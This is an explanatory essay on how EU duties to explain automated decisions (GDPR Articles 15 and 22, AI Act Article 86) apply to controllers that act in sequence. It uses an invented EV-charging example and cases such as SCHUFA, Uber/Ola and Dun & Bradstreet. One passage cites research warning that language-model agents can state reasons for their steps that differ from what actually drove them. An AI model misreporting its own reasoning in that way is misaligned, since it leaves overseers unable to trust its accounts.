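# Legal duties to explain automated decisions, applied to systems that act in sequences

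## Controllers that act in sequence, and what about them can be explained

A sequential controller makes repeated choices, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next. Examples include software that throttles car chargers to protect a local electricity grid, the driving system of an automated car, and an algorithm that places orders on a stock exchange. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights against certain fully automated decisions, and other articles give them a right to meaningful information about the logic behind those decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system, meaning an AI system in one of the categories to which the Act attaches its main duties. Both laws refer to "a decision"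 in the singular, and it is not obvious that a sequential controller makes a single decision.

Writers on automated decisions usually think of cases like a refused loan. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses one as its running example. A model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the bank refuses the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold. For one imaginary applicant, the estimate starts from a base of 0.4. Two recent defaults add 0.3, a low income adds 0.2 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The total is 0.8, so the bank refuses the loan. There is one set of inputs, one output and one moment at which the applicant's position changed, so an explanation only has to go through the inputs.

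A controller may make thousands of choices in a day, most of them too small for anyone to notice, and each depends on what the earlier ones did. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) noted that methods for finding counterfactual explanations (statements of what would have happened had a given input been different) had until then dealt mostly with one-step decisions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with software agents built on language models. Standard methods for scoring the influence of inputs could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but they did not reliably show which constraint an agent had broken in a particular failed run. These agents handled airline and assistant tasks rather than grid control, but the difficulty comes from acting in sequence,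 so it applies to grid controllers too.

### Terms and notation

The state is the situation at one moment. For an automated car, this is its own speed and the positions of the vehicles around it. An action is one output of the controller at that moment, such as a steering command, an order to buy or a power reduction. The policy is the rule, programmed or learned, by which the controller turns states into actions. As the controller runs, it produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions over time. The objective is the quantity that designers build or train the controller to maximise or minimise.

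An episode is a stretch of a trajectory with a chosen start and end, such as a crash, a trading day or a blackout. In machine learning the word often has a narrower sense. *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, uses it for interactions that break up naturally, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Many controllers have no such breaks. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* gives automated stock trading as its example of a task with no starting point and no final state. For these controllers, someone has to choose where the episode begins, and the choice affects the explanation. An investigator who starts at the opening bell will find different causes from one who starts ten minutes before prices fell.

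The usual mathematical model for all this is the Markov decision process. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it as five items, (S, A, p, r, γ): the set of states, the set of actions, the transition probabilities, the reward and a discount factor. At step t the controller observes the state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The environment moves to a new state with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and returns a number, the reward rₜ₊₁. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the series s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. The objective is to make the expected return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of future rewards:

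Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The action value q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. Real controllers often receive only partial information about the state, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls the observation. If a charging controller's inputs include the load on the transformer but nothing about the car owner's night shift, the night shift cannot be part of any true explanation of what the controller did.

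Engineers can write a policy by hand, such as "if the transformer is overloaded, reduce this charger". Anyone who can read the program can read the rule. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify the reward instead, and an algorithm learns the policy by trial. In Q-learning, for example, the algorithm keeps an estimate of each action value. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The result is often a neural network, which contains no line that an operator could quote to a customer. Beechey and colleagues write that such methods can find an optimal policy but do not explain the behaviour that follows from it. However, some learned policies are readable, and Saulières lists dozens of works in which the policy takes the form of rules, a decision tree or an equation.

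### Two homes behind one transformer

In this invented example, homes A and B each charge a car at 11 kW behind the same transformer, which is overloaded from 18:00 to 21:00. Every five minutes, a controller must cut one of the two homes to 4.2 kW. Its objective also penalises switching from one home to the other. A plugged in first, so the controller cuts A at 18:00 and keeps cutting it for three hours.

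The 4.2 kW figure comes from rules that Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), put in place from January 2024. They allow a network operator to reduce a private charge point or heat pump to that level while local overloading lasts. The switching penalty and the order of choice are made up.

Each action withholds 6.8 kW for five minutes, or about 0.57 kWh. The 36 actions together withhold 20.4 kWh. By 21:00, B's car has taken in 33 kWh and A's car 12.6 kWh. The Bundesnetzagentur estimates that two hours at 4.2 kW will usually charge a car for a 50-kilometre drive. At that rate, A loses a little over three kilometres of range from a single action and about 120 kilometres over the evening.

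The notation shows why the controller never changes its choice. Because past actions matter here, the state has to include which home is currently on reduced power. Suppose that both cars would charge all evening and that cutting either one relieves the transformer equally. Write c for the penalty on a switch. Then at every step after 18:00, under the best policy,

q(s, cut A) − q(s, cut B) = c.

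The overload affects both action values by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference and leaves only the penalty. Any c above zero keeps A on reduced power until 21:00. A single switch at 19:30 would have split the loss evenly, 10.2 kWh for each home, but would have incurred the penalty c once. The objective has no term for how the homes share the loss, so nothing in it outweighs that penalty.

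A's owner now asks, "Why me?", and the operator has three true answers. They differ in their explanation unit, meaning what is being explained, which can be an action, a sequence of interactions, or a policy. Saulières sorts the research by these same three targets.

| Explanation unit | Answer to A | The question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The transformer was over its limit. | Why did the controller cut anyone? |
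| Episode | The controller chose A at 18:00, because A had plugged in first, and kept to that choice. | Why A and not B? |
| Policy | The objective penalises switching, so the controller stays with the home it has already cut. | Why three hours and not turns? |

The overload answer doesn't explain why the controller didn't cut B. The transformer was just as overloaded for B, so if the controller had cut B instead, the operator could have sent B's owner the same sentence. Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), makes the general point that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but a poor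 one if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a test called the difference condition. As *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) restates it, explaining why P rather than Q requires finding a cause of P that is missing from the other case. The overload fails this test because it is present in both cases, while plugging in first passes because only A did it.

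An operator could improve the action-level answer for the cut at 19:35 by truthfully writing that the controller picked A because A was already on reduced power. That distinguishes A from B, but only by relying on the cut at 19:30, which is explained by the one at 19:25, and so on back to 18:00. Anyone who follows the chain to its start has explained the episode. The penalty treats the two homes alike. If B had plugged in first, the same penalty would have kept B at 4.2 kW all evening. The penalty explains why A stayed on reduced power for so long but not why it was A rather than B, so an owner who wants to know both needs the episode and the policy together.

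An explanation can also address either a controller's behaviour or its outcomes. Beechey and colleagues distinguish the two and criticise earlier work for often failing to separate them. Cutting A at 19:35 is part of the controller's behaviour, while the 20.4 kWh shortfall in A's car at the end of the evening is an outcome. No single action accounts for more than 0.57 kWh of that shortfall. The distinction matters legally because GDPR Article 22 covers only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

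### Explanation, record and justification

Tajouri and colleagues point out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines "explanation". They offer a workable definition, in which an explanation tells someone what actually happened in the process that led to a decision, with the aim of helping that person understand it. Two other things are easily mistaken for an explanation.

One is a record, meaning stored data on what happened. For A's evening it might consist of 36 rows, each with a time, a transformer load and the command "A to 4.2 kW". The rows can be complete and accurate without showing why the controller limited A, because quite different policies would have produced them. The controller might penalise switching, always cut whichever home plugged in first, or cut homes on a list that includes A's address. To tell these policies apart, an investigator needs the policy itself, or data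 from evenings on which the three would have acted differently.

The German rules call for a record in this sense. Operators must publish when and how they intervened, in a standard format on a joint platform. The Bundesnetzagentur says the purpose is to make overloading and the need for better networks visible to the public. Explaining to a household why it was affected is a separate matter. The draft AI Act summarised in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) also separates the two, covering record-keeping in Article 12 and transparency in Article 13.

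Adding causes to the rows helps only up to a point. Miller argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that showing someone a chain of causes is not enough to explain, because a lay person may be unable to interpret the chain and most of it will be irrelevant to their question. The records are still essential as raw material. Chaduvula and colleagues warn that the reasons a language-model agent gives for its steps can differ from what drove them, and they advise checking each reason against the log of what the agent did. The same caution applies to the reasons in a grid operator's letter to A.

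The other is a justification, a claim that the conduct was right. An explanation can be true without justifying the conduct. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) gives the example of an automated decision whose underlying logic is that the person belongs to an ethnic minority. Disclosing that logic fully explains the decision and gives the person grounds for contesting it as discrimination.

The reverse also happens. Suppose the operator tells A that frequent switching wears out equipment, and that A pays a lower network tariff in return for accepting control. Both could be good reasons for the scheme, but the engineers may have added the penalty for a different reason. The tariff also cannot explain why A was treated differently from B, since B gets it too. Tajouri and colleagues accept that a justification may appeal to a norm that played no part in the system's design, and they describe how such a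 justification can become a pretext. In their example, a company screens out job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires nearby to support the local economy.

Some philosophers would nonetheless put justification first. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for fairness and for people's ability to contest decisions than seeing its inner workings. They have a point about inner workings, because a neural network's weights would be no use to A's owner. But an owner who is told only that the scheme is sound will not learn that a switching penalty exists, and so cannot object to it.

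Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR requires a justification. Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit requirement in it. Malgieri (2021), in *“Just” Algorithms*, argues that the requirement is implicit in the regulation's general principles, the need to make contesting a decision meaningful, and the duty to assess the impact of risky processing. On this view, whoever runs the system must show why it is not unfair, discriminatory or unlawful. The two positions are not far apart, since a duty to demonstrate compliance can amount to a duty to justify without using the word. If Malgieri is right and the GDPR covers the charging scheme, the operator would have to defend the switching penalty and the absence of any term for sharing the loss, and proof that the transformer was overloaded would not justify either.

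## When many small automated choices count as a legal decision

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to the charging scheme only if what happened to home A meets the threshold in Article 22(1). That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions "at least" where Article 22 applies, and Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars have long disagreed about whether this right extends further. A household's claim to an explanation is therefore firm if it meets the threshold and only arguable otherwise.

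The GDPR's term for the organisation responsible for the processing is "controller". Because that word means something else in engineering, "operator" is less likely to cause confusion.

### The conditions in Article 22

The Court of Justice of the EU reads Article 22(1) as applying only when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

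The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, part of its explanatory preamble, gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. It also says a decision may include a "measure". A command that cuts a household's charging power fits that word. The command does not have to be based on a profile of the household, because Article 22 mentions profiling only as one form of automated processing.

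An employee's approval does not take a decision outside Article 22 if the approval is a formality. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Few sequential controllers leave room for such a review. Nobody at a network operator will reconsider the choice between A and B every five minutes. An engineer in a control room may be able to override the software, but unless the engineer looks at A's case, it is hard to call the power to override involvement in the decision about A.

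The difficult condition is that the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an agency refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. For "similarly significant" effects, the test in the 2018 guidelines is whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Most of the examples in the guidelines are single outcomes, such as losing access to credit or a job. In one, however, advertisers regularly target a person in financial difficulty with high-interest loans, and the person may take up the offers and fall further into debt. A single advert would rarely do that, so the authorities seem to have taken the repetition into account.

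A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An operator relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

### From the loan refusal to the score behind it

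SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

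In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not then demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced it, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

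The ruling matters for systems that act in sequence, where one component scores people and another acts on the scores. A fraud score that largely determines which driver gets a trip could itself count as a decision, even before the system assigns any trip.

The judgment in OQ's case is less helpful on small effects that build up. The Court said a decision can include "a number of acts which may affect the data subject in many ways", but it was explaining why a credit score qualifies. It more likely meant that different kinds of act can be decisions than that a series of acts can form one decision. The case involved one score and one refusal, and the refusal was serious enough by itself.

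### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The clearest case of a court adding small automated choices together involved ride-hailing. In July 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union, which represents drivers in the UK, filed a complaint against Uber in Amsterdam. Fortune (2020) reported that Uber's algorithms used data on drivers' performance to allocate rides, so factors such as driving behaviour and passengers' messages to customer support partly determined what drivers earned. Drivers for Ola, a rival platform, brought a similar case.

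In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court considered Uber's "batched matching", which matched drivers and passengers in groups, and its "upfront pricing", which calculated fares in advance. The court accepted that these systems had some influence on how the contract between Uber and a driver worked in practice, but found no legal or similarly significant effect. It also accepted Uber's account that employees had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud, so those decisions were not solely automated.

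Ola lost on one point, the monetary penalties its software imposed on drivers for rides it classified as invalid. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the court found these penalties significant because they affected the drivers' rights under their agreement with Ola. Each penalty took money that the driver would otherwise have been owed, so even one could count as significant, and the judges did not need to add them together. Trip assignment is different because a driver who misses one trip has usually lost only a chance to earn, and another trip may follow a minute later.

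The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this in three rulings on 4 April 2023. The first (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793) dealt with requests for information about Uber's matching, pricing and driver ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. The second (2023:796) concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. In the third (2023:804), according to WageIndicator, Ola drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys.

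The drivers won on most of the systems this time. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights* lists the automated decisions that met the legal test: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. The companies therefore owed the drivers information about the logic behind those decisions.

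The Court of Appeal considered Uber's dynamic pricing system "taken as a whole" and referred to the "successive decisions" that determine a driver's income. The price of one short trip hardly affects a driver's livelihood, but the prices of all the driver's trips together make up that livelihood, apart from tips and work for other platforms. Because the court looked at income, it did not have to find that any single fare was significant.

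The two phrases support slightly different readings. "Taken as a whole" suggests that the pricing system itself affects the driver, so the relevant unit is close to the policy. "Successive decisions" suggests a series of actions whose effects belong together, which is closer to an episode. On the policy reading, a driver could ask from the first day of work how the system sets prices. On the episode reading, the driver might first have to show how the prices had affected their earnings over some period.

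Neither reading requires proof that a driver earned less than under another system. If automated prices determine someone's income, they affect that person significantly even if the income turns out to be good. A claim for damages, however, requires an actual loss. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out a 2026 collective action in which a drivers' foundation alleges that Uber's automated decisions caused drivers to earn less. The foundation seeks compensation and wants Uber to destroy the personal data it used for its "dynamic models". To succeed on lost earnings, it will need to compare what drivers earned with what they would have earned otherwise.

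The deactivation ruling depended on the extent of human involvement. A deactivated driver could no longer work through Uber, which WageIndicator describes as a significant loss of income, so one decision was enough to show the effect. Uber pointed to the employees who had checked the algorithm's findings. The court found that these checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

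Uber maintained that people had made the deactivation decisions, as the District Court had accepted, and said that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances. It then failed to give two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, the explanation the court had ordered. On 5 October 2023 the District Court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties (WageIndicator, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, 2023), which equals 146 days of non-compliance at the set rate of €4,000 a day. The penalties related to the deactivations, so the ruling adds no authority to the reasoning about successive prices, which rests on the view of one national appeal court.

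### The argument for adding effects together

Stated in general terms, the argument for treating a run of small choices as a significant decision has five premises.

1. Each output of the controller is a decision, or part of one, in the broad sense the Court of Justice gave the word.
2. Nobody is meaningfully involved in making these choices.
3. The choices concern the same person and use that person's data.
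4. Together they determine something important for that person, even though no single choice does.
5. Article 22 allows a court to measure the effect of the run instead of the effect of each choice.

If all five conditions hold, the run counts as a legal decision. Evidence about the system can settle most of the first four. The fifth, which matters most, is a question of law.

The best reason to treat many small automated choices as one decision is that operators could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision into pieces. A platform that sets each driver's pay once a month, entirely by software, is plainly making a significant automated decision. If it instead sets 400 fares during the month and arrives at the same total, the driver has the same income and the same interest in knowing how the software calculated it. A rule that protected the driver only in the monthly system would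 make protection depend on how the engineers had arranged the calculation. The Court of Justice's concern about a gap in protection in the SCHUFA case lends some support to this reasoning, although the gap there came from splitting the work between companies rather than across time.

When the choices are linked, there is another reason to count them as one decision. Home A's 35 later cuts all followed from the choice at 18:00, so treating each cut as a separate decision would misdescribe how the controller works.

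The wording of Article 22 makes it harder to count many small choices as one decision, because it refers to "a decision" that has the required effect and gives people the right to contest "the decision". A complaint against 400 fares would also be hard for an employee to handle, since reviewing them one by one would take days and changing one would barely affect the total. The employee could instead review the rule that produced the fares, or correct the total, but the complaint would then be about the policy or the period, which is quite different from the example of a refused loan.

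Legal certainty is a more serious problem. Article 22 is a prohibition, so an operator needs to know on the first day whether it applies. If a run of choices becomes significant only after 200 days, the first 199 look lawful at the time. Operators could address this by assessing the policy in advance. An operator that expects its software to set someone's pay for the length of a contract, for example, can foresee the effect. Advance assessment will not help much when the effect depends on unusual circumstances, such as a run of bad luck.

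The argument that small automated choices can add up to a legal decision needs limits, and Article 22 supplies only some of them. Over enough years, the delays from automated traffic lights add up to days of a commuter's life, but few people would call those delays a significant automated decision about that commuter.

Effects in a run add up only if they fall on the same person, because Article 22 protects a person from what affects "him or her". Suppose 36 homes shared the overloaded transformer, and the controller cut each of them for five minutes in turn. It would withhold the same 20.4 kWh, but no household would lose more than 0.57 kWh, which is nowhere near the threshold. Spreading a burden across many people can therefore take an operator outside Article 22, even where concentrating the same burden on one person may bring it within the article.

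To count as one decision, the choices must all affect the same interest of the person, such as income, mobility or access to a service, but they need not all harm it. An Uber driver may get a good fare at noon and a poor one at one o'clock, and both contribute to the day's income. Adding a delayed car charge to an unwelcome advert and a low fare would make little sense, even if the same company was responsible for all three.

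Whether the effects must accumulate depends on the kind of claim. If fares determine a driver's income, gains and losses are part of what determines it even when they cancel out. But if the complaint is about a burden, a later action that removes the burden should count. Suppose a pricing policy pays one driver 50 cents less per trip than a comparable driver, for 100 trips a week. The difference is €50 after a week and €2,600 after a year. If the policy gives the money back in the second half of each week, the driver has little to complain about except the delay.

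Article 22 sets no period over which to measure these effects, and neither does the phrase "successive decisions". A claimant could lengthen the period until almost any effect looked large, and an operator could shorten it until almost any effect disappeared. The period should therefore depend on the interest affected. For pay, a month is a natural choice because people pay rent and other bills monthly. For charging an electric car, the relevant moment is when the owner next needs the car. Choosing the period is the same problem as choosing where an episode begins and ends, except that it can determine whether the person has any rights under Article 22.

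### Applying the test to a charger, a car and a trading algorithm

Home A's charging data are personal data if the operator can connect the charge point to a customer, which it normally can because it has to know whose connection it is controlling. This is true even if the software handles only a device number, as long as the operator can look up the household. The choice between A and B is also fully automated, so whether it counts as a legal decision depends on how significantly it affects the household.

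By 21:00, A's car has enough extra charge for about 75 kilometres, compared with nearly 200 for B's. When the overload ends, A can charge at the full 11 kW again. Adding the missing 20.4 kWh takes about an hour and 50 minutes, so A's car reaches B's 21:00 level before 23:00. An owner who next drives at seven in the morning has lost nothing that matters. The car makes up the shortfall each night, so twenty such evenings amount to twenty delays while the owner was asleep or at home, not a loss of 408 kWh.

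An owner who leaves for a night shift at 21:00 sets off with the battery still short of charge. One such evening may mean a stop at a public charger. If the controller does the same thing throughout the winter, the owner must repeatedly pay for public charging or find another way to work. The owner's position then begins to resemble that of the Uber drivers, because the controller's successive choices affect the owner's income. The controller has no data about the shift, but Article 22 depends on the decision's effect, so the missing data is not an obvious defence.

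Even then, the operator could argue that national law authorises the cuts, since the German rules let network operators reduce charging during local overloads. This exception applies only if the law contains suitable safeguards for the person affected. It is also unclear whether permission to reduce a household's charging power allows the operator to choose the same household every night.

The car that swerves towards a pedestrian presents almost the reverse problem. It may issue dozens of steering commands in two seconds, but if it hits the pedestrian, the result is one injury. That injury is indisputably significant, so there is no need to add small effects together. It is less clear that Article 22 was meant for this kind of event.

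The first doubt is whether the car's sensor data about the pedestrian is personal data. The GDPR applies to it only if someone could identify the pedestrian by means reasonably likely to be used. A video image showing a face usually meets that test; the Court of Justice held in the Ryneš case (2014) that a camera image is personal data if the person can be identified from it. A laser scan that shows the pedestrian as a moving cluster of points may not. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not count as personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, which would have made it easier for a car operator to place such data outside the GDPR. EU governments want to keep the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026.

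If a self-driving car uses personal data when it swerves, a literal reading of Article 22 of the GDPR would make the swerve an automated decision that significantly affects the pedestrian, and the operator would need an exception. The pedestrian has no contract with the operator and has not consented, so only a law authorising automated driving could provide one. Article 22's safeguards are also hard to apply. Nobody can intervene between the car detecting an obstacle and turning the wheel, and contesting the decision afterwards does not undo an injury. These difficulties suggest that a court would hesitate to treat emergency steering as an Article 22 decision, even though the wording could cover it. The pedestrian has more to gain from liability and product safety law.

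The GDPR protects natural persons, so data about a company's orders are not personal data unless they also relate to an identifiable person, such as a named trader. Article 22 therefore does not apply to an algorithm that trades with companies and sees only anonymous prices and quantities, even if its orders are counted together as one decision. If a pension fund loses money over a thousand trades with the algorithm, its members may lose money too. Those members are natural persons, but the algorithm has processed no data about them and made no choice concerning any of them.

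The answer would be different for a retail broker whose software sells a customer's holdings when they no longer cover the customer's borrowing. The broker processes an identified customer's account data, and a single forced sale can wipe out that person's savings. Trading can therefore fall under Article 22, but most of what trading algorithms do on exchanges doesn't concern an identifiable person in the way the provision requires.

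### A pending case on automated bills

A Bulgarian case could show how the Court of Justice treats a bill made up of many automated charges. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a telecoms company's lawsuit against a customer who had not paid his bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation was an automated decision-making system under Article 86(1) of the AI Act, and raised questions about its transparency, fairness and human review. In November 2024, the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to the Court.

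In the first question in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (EUR-Lex, 2025), the Bulgarian judges ask whether a consumer has the right to know how, and from what elements and parameters, the company generated "automated decisions (invoices)". They thus treat the invoice as the decision. An invoice covers the charges for a whole billing period, so the contract has already fixed when the sequence of charges starts and ends. Uber's drivers had no such predefined period for assessing the effect of successive fares.

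The case may still leave the aggregation question open. The questions before the Court are based on the AI Act and consumer law, so it could answer them without interpreting GDPR Article 22. It could also find that telecom billing is not a high-risk use, in which case Article 86 of the AI Act would not apply. There appears to have been no opinion or judgment by early December 2026.

### The proposed change to Article 22

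The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal replaced the statement that people have a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the circumstances in which an operator may make them. It also allowed an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if the operator could have made the decision in another way.

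The Council, which represents EU governments, first removed this amendment. It is absent from the changes kept in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), issued on 20 February, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed its removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council presidency then reintroduced a milder version, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) note of 17 April explains. This version kept the right, the prohibition and the existing exceptions, and a recital would clarify that "necessary" for a contract does not mean that only software could make the decision. The recital was still in the draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) of 22 June.

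EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), but it is not yet law. Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. The governments and Parliament must then negotiate a common text.

The clarification about contracts would matter most to platforms like Uber. A platform may now find it difficult to argue that software must set every fare, because a person could set a tariff instead. Under the clarified rule, that possibility would no longer defeat the argument, but the platform would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract. A network operator that controls chargers under a contract with each household could make the same argument. Both the Commission's wording and the Council's compromise keep "a decision" and the threshold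 of legal or similarly significant effect, so neither settles whether the effects of many small choices may be added together.

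## What a GDPR explanation must contain

If the cuts to home A together amount to a decision under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires the operator to give the owner, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the owner. The regulation defines none of these terms. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for information that an operator must give without being asked, around the time it obtains someone's data. The system has not cut anyone's power at that stage, so the operator can only describe the policy. A request under Article 15 can come later, when there are also cuts on a particular evening to explain.

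### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading ruling on these words is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) decided in 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had assessed CK automatically and found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it disclosed a score that contradicted the refusal by showing very good credit.

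Austrian authorities and courts disagreed about what the agency owed CK. The data protection authority ordered it to disclose meaningful information. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in 2019 that CK could not understand her score from what she had received, but did not say what would be enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had already complied, although it had disclosed nothing new. CK challenged this decision before Vienna's Administrative Court. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General advising the Court, reports in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the expert also wanted the agency to disclose at least 25 comparable assessments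 of other people so that CK could check this information.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in reaching that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must understand how the system used that data, but press releases are not binding.

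Under the ruling, the operator of a sequential controller cannot just send A's owner the weights of a neural network or the log of 36 commands. The judges were thinking of the steps in one credit calculation, but a list of 36 cuts is no easier to understand.

Article 15 gives people access to their personal data whether or not Article 22 applies, and the Court pointed to this general right as the way to check that the data are correct. A household whose losses fall below the Article 22 threshold can therefore obtain the system's log of what happened, even if its claim to an explanation is doubtful.

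The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account of how the software might have reached its result is not enough. The Court said that if CK's real credit profile differed from the one the agency had shown her, the agency had to explain the procedure that produced the real one.

### Factors and weights

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had defined the required explanation differently in the Uber and Ola cases. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that the companies had to tell drivers which factors the systems considered and what weight each factor had "on an aggregate level". The information also had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision.

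The first part comes from the 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities. Richard de la Tour quotes the passage, which describes factors and aggregate weights as "general information". Such information fits the policy best, because a weight calculated over many choices describes how the system usually behaves.

Aggregate weights can mislead when choices are linked. Suppose the operator measures weight by counting which factor settled each choice between A and B. The choice at 18:00 depended on the order of plugging in, and the other 35 depended on which home was already on reduced power. The operator could truthfully report weights of about 3% and 97%. A's owner would conclude that plugging in first had hardly mattered, even though it determined the whole evening.

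Drivers must be able to understand the reasons for a decision, and what counts as the reasons depends on what the court has identified as the decision. A deactivated Uber driver can expect reasons for that one deactivation. For pricing, the court looked at drivers' income rather than single fares, so the reasons have to cover the policy or a period of work, because reasons for one fare would not explain the income.

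The CJEU's formula also combines a policy, described by "procedure and principles", with a "result" for a particular person. In CK's case, the result was one credit profile. For home A, it could be the cut at 19:35 or the whole evening's shortfall. The Court had no reason to choose between a single action and a whole episode, because a credit assessment has only one step.

### If the neighbour had plugged in first

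The CJEU suggested that an organisation could explain profiling by telling the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is called a counterfactual explanation. It is fairly simple to produce for a credit score, because the agency can change CK's address or age in the formula and calculate the score again.

The answer for the charging controller depends on when the change takes effect. Suppose B had plugged in first. A one-step counterfactual changes this fact at one moment, say 19:00, and leaves the earlier part of the evening unchanged. A is still the home on reduced power at 19:00, so switching to B would still incur the penalty, and the controller cuts A again. A whole-trajectory counterfactual makes the change before the first choice and reruns the evening from 18:00. The controller then cuts B first and keeps cutting B, so B loses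 all 20.4 kWh.

| Change | Home cut at 19:00 | Withheld from A by 21:00 |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 20.4 kWh |
| B plugged in first, changed at 19:00 | A | 20.4 kWh |
| B plugged in first, changed from 18:00 | B | 0 kWh |
| B already on reduced power, changed at 19:00 | B | 6.8 kWh |

If A's owner asks whether plugging in first mattered, the answer is "no" according to the second row of the table and "yes, entirely" according to the third. Testing every cut separately does not solve the problem, because the one-step test changes the outcome only at 18:00. Adding up all 36 tests would therefore attribute 0.57 kWh to the order of plugging in, while rerunning the whole evening attributes 36 times as much.

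The last row shows what the controller did use at 19:00, namely which home was already on reduced power. That is also information about A's household, even though the operator's own software created it, so an operator could truthfully give it as a one-step answer. But the change in that row could not have happened under this policy. If A plugged in first, B would never have been the home on reduced power at 19:00.

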